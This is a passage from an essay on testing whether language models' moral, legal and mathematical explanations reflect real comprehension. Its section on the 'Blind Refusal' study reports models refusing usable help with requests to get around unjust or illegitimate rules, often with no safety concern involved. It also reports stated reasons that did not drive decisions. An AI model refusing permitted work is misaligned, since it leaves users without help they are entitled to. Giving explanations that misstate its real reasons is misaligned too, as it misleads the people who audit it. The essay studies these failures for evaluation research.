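Another problem is that models have probably seen many discussions of Heinz and the trolley problem in training. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) describes a study in which researchers altered well-known medical ethics scenarios. The models sometimes missed the change and usually reverted to the well-known answer. A model that does this may be reciting, in which case its answer to a famous dilemma is weak evidence of how it handles a new one.

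Short, polished dilemmas also make it easier for the model to identify the morally relevant features. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that tests may inflate performance if the text already highlights these features. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), which also uses the Heinz dilemma, recommends adding versions that change just one relevant feature.

### Reasons that don't fit the action

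A mismatch between a reason and an action is stronger evidence of a problem than the same reason appearing across dilemmas. If the lender's model writes "Three missed payments rule out a loan" and then approves applicant 1, neither consistency nor similarity between cases can explain the mismatch. Either the stated reason did not determine the decision, or something the model left out outweighed it. The explanation is therefore a poor guide to this decision, though the model may still be able to reason about loans.

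Kasat and colleagues' measure of mismatch has its own problem because it has to assign a stage to an action. In one chart, they treat breaking a rule as the "principled" choice. In the doctor's dilemma, nearly all the models followed the rule. If the rule is to tell the truth, a model could defend following it by citing the patient's right to know, which is a post-conventional reason. Counting this as a mismatch would be a mistake. A better test would be whether the argument supports the chosen action, without assigning the action a stage.

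The models' choices are also evidence that they didn't treat the six dilemmas as the same problem. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, but their choices about Heinz and the lifeboat were mixed. The paper says that the choice depended on the dilemma, not the model. The models might still have been recalling standard answers.

### Changing what matters morally

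Studies with new cases can show whether reasons follow the relevant facts. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help in getting around a rule. In the control cases, the rule was just and fairly applied. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was indefensible, someone applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. The researchers tested 18 configurations of models from seven families.

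| | Response considers whether the rule deserves obedience | Response gives usable help |
|---|---|---|
| Just rule | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Undermined rule | 57.5% | 24.6% |

The models' reasons changed with the cases much more than their actions did. When models withheld help with an undermined rule, 56.5% of their responses still discussed what was wrong with the rule. Safety concerns don't fully explain why models withheld help, because they did so in 59.6% of the undermined-rule cases that required no dangerous knowledge.

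The 57.5% is probably too high, because a judge model did the coding and human reviewers found that it coded such discussion as present too readily. Some of the contrast also comes from the study design, since a control case contains no specific defect to discuss. The two groups also consist of different stories, not pairs that differ in one fact. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models give the same moral reasoning whatever the case.

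The mismatch with the actions may be due to how developers train models after pretraining rather than to poor reasoning. Lazar, a co-author of the study, explains the refusals this way. The variation between models is consistent with this explanation. GPT-5.4 configurations helped with only 7.7% to 10.8% of the undermined rules. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of them, but also with 33.5% of the just ones.

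Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled change in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* They wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups, varying the people's ages, genders, social status, fitness and number. A judge model sorted the reasons given into 16 types. Half the types were consequentialist (about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved), and the rest were deontological (about duties and principles, such as treating everyone equally). The main score was the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones.

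Every model's reasons were more consequentialist when the groups differed in size. This would be expected if a model uses the numbers, because saving more lives is a reason to choose a group only if that group is larger. Both types of reason appeal to general principles, so a coder using Kohlberg's stages could put them all at stages 5 and 6 and miss the change.

Averaging can also hide the pattern. Across all the cases, the score had no clear relation to a model's general ability (r = −0.23), but more capable models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups were unequal and more deontological ones when they were equal. Explanations written after the decision were more consequentialist than reasoning written before it.

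Tafveez's study includes edits of single facts, and the models' reasons were less reliable in these tests. In selected cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had skipped the inspection, raising the stated probability of a problem to 70% changed only 30% of its decisions, though it mentioned the increase at least 92% of the time. Presenting the evidence as a report that the model could look for, instead of as scattered records, changed 48% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, but the models acknowledged this change only 20% to 68% of the time. A model could mention an edit that didn't change its decision, or omit one that did, while the code for its reason stayed the same.

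Other studies left the morally relevant facts unchanged. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. Embeddings of the lists with and without distractions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86. Kilov and colleagues warn that generic, template-like lists would pass this test too, but lists for unrelated cases had an average similarity of only 0.61, so the models weren't writing the same list for every case.

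Verdicts can be less stable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four older models on 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits to the text changed 7.5% of the verdicts, within the 4% to 13% that changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, with the same conflict, changed 24.3%. The models did respond to differences between texts, but some of the differences that changed their verdicts had little to do with who was at fault.

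## What repeated wording shows about comprehension

A model that gives the same reason in every case may have ignored the differences between the cases, or the repetition may be justified. The more often a model that understood the cases would also repeat itself, the weaker the repetition is as evidence of poor comprehension.

### Repetition as evidence

Suppose an auditor has 200 loan systems. Half comprehend the applications, and half are *shallow*, meaning they can't pick out and use the facts that matter. The auditor gives each system a set of applications and notes whether it explains all its decisions in the same words.

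On a narrow task, where most refusals have similar causes, 80 of the 100 shallow systems and 40 of the 100 comprehending ones repeat themselves. Since 80 of these 120 systems are shallow, repetition raises the probability that a system is shallow from 50% to 67%. On a task with varied cases, 80 shallow systems still repeat themselves but only 10 comprehending ones do, so repetition raises the probability to 80 in 90, or 89%.

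Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds of shallowness afterwards = odds before × (share of shallow systems that repeat / share of comprehending systems that repeat)

The ratio is 2 on the narrow task and 8 on the varied one. The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If the auditor had good reason to think that only one system in ten was shallow, repetition would raise the probability that this system is shallow from 10% to 18% on the narrow task and to 47% on the varied one.

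Several things make a comprehending system more likely to repeat itself:

- **Similar cases.** The same reason may be right for every applicant, and some tasks invite set phrases, as e-SNLI did.
- **A required format.** A lender's form may offer a few standard reasons and no room for anything else.
- **Instructions.** The lender may tell the model to cite its lending standards and give no details.
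- **A house style.** A model that the lender has fine-tuned on its old letters will tend to reproduce their phrasing, whatever else it can do.

If the instructions are strict enough, every system repeats itself. The ratio is then 1, and the auditor learns nothing from the repetition.

Fewer shallow systems would also repeat themselves if their developers trained them to vary their wording, and many would then write something like set C. Suppose only 30% of shallow systems repeat themselves, compared with 40% of comprehending ones. Seeing repetition would then lower the probability that a system is shallow from 50% to 43%.

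Finding repetition in more narrow sets may add little evidence, because the sets may share a cause. If a required format caused the repetition in the first of ten sets, it will cause it in the other nine as well. An auditor who multiplied the odds by 2 for each set would then conclude that the system is almost certainly shallow, even though the last nine sets added no evidence. The auditor would learn more by lifting the format requirement and running one set again.

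All these percentages are invented. To estimate real ones, researchers would have to sort models by an independent test of comprehension and then count how often the models in each group repeat their wording on a given task.

### From the same words to a missing ability

Inferring poor comprehension from repeated wording takes two steps, and either can fail, but the calculation treats them as one. The first step, from repeated wording to unused facts, holds only if a model's explanations reflect what it actually used. When models chose between drugs, policies or software, their choices depended more closely on the options' attributes than their stated reasons did. Stock phrases in written reasoning are an equally poor guide to what a model used, since several models solved about as many problems without them.

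A model may be able to use facts that it ignored, because its decision may not have required them. If all four loan applicants were 17 and the lender never lent to minors, a competent model could refuse them all without looking at their debts. It might still use the debts correctly for an adult.

Uncertainty about the two steps also compounds. If there is an 80% chance that the model did not use the differences, and 70% of models that do not use them cannot use them, the chance that both are true is 56%.

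An auditor can test comprehension better by removing a decisive fact from a file and checking whether the system changes its decision correctly. Suppose 90% of comprehending systems and 20% of shallow ones pass this test. Before the test, a system that repeated itself on varied cases has an 89% probability of being shallow. Passing lowers that probability to 64%, and passing again with a second, unrelated fact lowers it to 28%. The last figure assumes that a shallow system's chance of passing the second test does not depend on whether it passed the first.

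### Formulaic judgments that use the facts

Legal writing can be both formulaic and specific, because courts often apply the same series of questions to very different facts. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They gave it the facts from each judgment, which averaged nearly 5,000 words, and asked it to assess the case and predict whether the Court had found a violation.

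The Court asks whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three law students compared GPT 5.4's assessments of 22 cases with the Court's own. The model included these four steps 94% to 98% of the time according to the paper's text, but 96% to 100% according to its main table. Even when the prompt didn't list the steps, the model usually followed them, presumably because it had learned this standard legal doctrine in training.

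The assessments also drew on the particular case. GPT 5.4 never cited a paragraph number that didn't exist, and it cited 81% to 86% of the paragraphs it had seen that the Court relied on. It cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13, which made it easier to include the right ones. But if a case had 50 paragraphs of facts, 21 random citations would include only 42% of the relevant ones on average, so the model's selection probably wasn't random.

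Citing the right paragraph doesn't guarantee a good argument. One case concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey. In one assessment, GPT 5.4 wrote that the evidence strongly supported finding the interference unlawful, but never reached a firm conclusion. It also gave weight to a lower court's ruling that Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned. The European Court accepted that prison staff couldn't reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages, a practical point the model missed. The comparison on lawfulness is partly unfair, because the Court knew from the parties' submissions, which the model didn't have, that nobody disputed it.

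Raina and colleagues conclude that the analyses are "structurally complete but substantively shallow". The students' ratings were more favorable, with average scores for how comprehensive the steps were ranging from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, depending on the prompt. The predictions don't resolve this difference, because GPT 5.4 was right in 17 or 18 of the 22 cases, and always guessing "violation" would have been right in 17. The quality of an assessment was also almost unrelated to whether its prediction was correct (r = 0.08).

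The study therefore shows that a model can follow the same four steps in every assessment without ignoring the facts in the files. It doesn't establish strong legal judgment, because accurate citations aren't enough to show that the model reasoned like the Court.

### Polished judgments that fail

Fluent legal prose can also hide serious mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates must write a judgment on an unfamiliar case. To pass, they need at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. The researchers gave the models access to laws and earlier rulings, and the official examiners marked the answers.

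| Model | Substance (out of 90) | Language (out of 10) | Total | Total from GPT-4o as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 7 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 7 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude got 70% of the marks for language but about a third or less of the marks for substance. All three models scored zero for their use of legal provisions. The examiners found that GPT-4.1 had created a legal problem that wasn't in the case and Claude had cited articles that didn't exist. Yet the judgments had looked sound at first glance, even to the examiners.

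Claude's account of the facts was generally accurate, but Claude had copied most of it from the exam paper. Its judgment would therefore have scored well on input dependence despite the faulty legal argument.

The last column of the table shows that a model can easily miss such faults when it grades the work of others. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it passed all three judgments with high marks. It gave each 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, where the examiners had given zero, and scored the worst judgment only five points below the best.

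This was one case, with one attempt per model, and newer models have long since replaced all three, so the scores don't show what models can do at the end of 2026. They do show that a model can write varied, professional and case-specific text and still use the facts and the law poorly. An auditor therefore can't treat a lack of repetition as proof of comprehension.

### Solving problems and judging solutions

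*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can now solve open problems in research mathematics on their own, including some posed by Paul Erdős, so a formulaic style does not mean that a model's ability is low. But the paper's experiments show that models that solve problems well can be much worse at judging other people's solutions.

Sun and colleagues took school and competition maths problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning without changing the answer. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted a necessary step, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions and examples explaining that such flaws should lower the grade. A grade below 3 counted as correct.

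Each of the nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. The share of damaged solutions they graded correctly ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, with GPT 5 at 51.6%. When the answer was wrong as well as the reasoning, every model detected the error at least 97.4% of the time.

In a separate study with 195 people, participants solved 80.8% of the problems and graded 74.5% of the damaged solutions correctly. All their problems came from a set of school maths questions, while the models also faced harder ones. People were close to chance at noticing deleted steps, which readers often fill in for themselves. Even so, the gap between solving and grading was far smaller for people than for most of the models.

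The models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answer matched, and then missed the flaws. To test whether the answer caused the lenient grades, Sun and colleagues took damaged solutions that four open models had accepted and increased the final number by one. The models then rejected 51% to 87% of the solutions, even though the faulty reasoning was unchanged. Next, the researchers left the right answer in the text and replaced only the models' internal activity at that point with the activity the wrong answer had produced. This changed 52% to 86% of the verdicts.

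The most striking example of boilerplate is a circular "solution" to a word problem. Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks, so he has 20 trucks. The solution attributes this number to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and a "Law of Categorical Consistency", neither of which exists. GPT 6 Astra called the jargon unnecessary but gave full marks, crediting the writer with an equation that wasn't there. The grade has some basis, because the solution does mention that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles. This confirms the answer but doesn't show how to find it.

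A model that solves a problem, and solves it again with different numbers, comprehends it in the working sense of the word. It can still misjudge whether someone else's explanation uses the numbers properly. This matters for the many studies in which one model rates another's reasons, because the judge may accept an empty explanation when the answer is correct. Researchers can check for this by showing the judge the same explanation with a wrong answer.

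### Comprehension as a stable pattern

Whether a model with such uneven abilities understands anything also depends on what understanding is. One philosophical tradition looks for stable patterns in what a system does. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, argues that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel as a believer typically would, whatever mechanism produces those dispositions.

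Because he thinks conscious experience is part of full belief, Schwitzgebel introduces "belief\*" for systems that may not be conscious. A language model believes\* a statement if it:

- consistently affirms the statement when someone asks about it directly
- often uses the statement where it is relevant to something else
- rarely contradicts it or claims not to know
- draws the obvious conclusions from it
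- keeps doing all this until it meets evidence against the statement

His account is about belief, but it extends naturally to comprehension. A model that comprehends the lender's rules would decide edited files correctly and would also answer correctly if asked whether another missed payment would help.

On this view, repeated wording counts against a model only if the pattern requires it to say different things about different cases. A model that believes\* that missed payments rule out a loan should say so every time the question comes up. Even when the pattern does require different answers, an instruction to send everyone set A's sentence could excuse the model. Schwitzgebel similarly points out that a paralysed person can believe something without acting on it.

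In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that models mostly fell short of belief\* except on common knowledge. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

More recent models are more consistent, at least in some kinds of decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number could explain a model's answers to 16 differently worded prompts about the same case. The study used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked how likely something was, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet.

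For each case they inferred a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. If p is the probability that the model says yes to a particular decision prompt, then:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z))

α and β are fitted for each prompt, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The test is strict because the same z must fit every prompt about the case.

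For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is roughly the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing scores 0.5. Weaker models did much worse. They also treated equivalent choices differently. For example, they required a higher probability before acting if the prompt described the action as a bet. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

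High concordance shows that a system's answers varied with the cases in a regular way, however similar the wording of any explanations. A system that answered every case identically couldn't get a high score, because there would be no order to predict. But high concordance doesn't show that the beliefs were correct or took account of the right facts, since a model that consistently treated a new telephone number as a sign of risk could also score well.

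### Explaining a concept and using it

Consistency across prompts doesn't show whether a model can apply what it explains. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts with how people test each other. A few exam questions can reveal whether a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, a student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make predictable mistakes, so a teacher can choose questions that expose the misunderstanding.

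A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions about a concept such that any person who answers them all correctly also judges every other use of the concept correctly. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets other uses of the concept wrong. The name comes from the sham villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models could apply concepts they had defined correctly, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time at editing one. For recognising examples, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 corresponds to guessing, so about 27% of the answers were wrong.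 GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

These rates describe models from 2025 or earlier, not current ones. The comparison with people also relies on examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept supposedly wouldn't make, rather than on human scores for the same tasks. But the argument about tests doesn't depend on the exact rates. An exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways as people do.

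The same problem affects a reader's suspicion of repeated wording. A teacher who gets the same paragraph in answer to ten different questions can be fairly sure that the student hasn't understood them, because the teacher knows how often students repeat themselves when they understand and when they don't. These are the rates used in the auditor's calculation. They may be quite different for a model that has learned a house style or whose raters preferred familiar text, so a reader can't infer them from experience with people.

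A good explanation is equally weak evidence of comprehension if the model only has to recite it. Applying Mancoridis and colleagues' approach to the loans would mean testing whether the model can use the rule it states. It would have to sort new applications, write one that fails only because of missed payments, and edit a refused application so that it passes. If it could do all three, identical letters would be a flaw in the letters rather than in the model's comprehension. If it couldn't, even the specific reasons in set B would only give the appearance of comprehension.

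### The right behaviour from the wrong process

All these tests measure what a model does, and some philosophers think that is not enough. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a team that writes down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. A machine stores the list, and when someone types a sentence, it finds a conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It can respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to the people who wrote the list. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

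Block claims only that some processes, such as looking up stored replies, rule out intelligence. He grants that Martians with mental processes quite different from ours could be intelligent.

Repeated wording is therefore only indirect evidence of how an output was produced, and varied wording is no better. The team could store a different, fitting explanation for every applicant, and the machine would still understand nothing about loans. Block also describes a real program, written by Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s, that imitated a psychiatrist by filling templates. It could answer "You don't agree with me" with "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" just by reusing the person's words with the pronouns swapped.

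A short program could produce set B in much the same way, by checking each file against four rules and inserting the first failure into "Refused because of". It would pass the edit tests, since removing the missed payments would change its decision. In the working sense of the word, this program comprehends these few simple cases. Block would presumably say it lacks the richness of processing that intelligence requires, although he doesn't say exactly what that richness is.

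*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects his conclusion. It argues that the stored-conversation machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it is unintelligent. If so, there should be a behavioural test that the machine would fail, and auditors wouldn't need to examine its internal process.

Nobody could build Block's machine in practice. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible texts of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones would still be far too many to store, so a language model can't have a stored reply for every conversation. It could have memorised answers to familiar cases, however, so the suspicion of "moral ventriloquism" is more plausible for the Heinz dilemma than for a new dilemma.

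Experiments on small models give some idea of what happens between these extremes. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a model that Charles Jin at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained on programs for a simulated robot. A probe could read the robot's position and direction from the model's internal activity. To check that the probe hadn't learned to work these out on its own, Jin changed the meanings of the robot's commands. The result implied that the model itself was tracking the robot, which a table of stored answers wouldn't do.

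Keyon Vafa, one of the researchers behind the potemkin study, and his colleagues trained another model on taxi journeys in New York. It produced usable routes, but the map of Manhattan they reconstructed from its internal state contained nonexistent flyovers and connections between streets. When the researchers added road closures and diversions, these defects led the model to suggest impossible routes. An auditor who can't see inside the lender's model can still look for this kind of failure by giving it applications that combine facts in ways its past cases never did.
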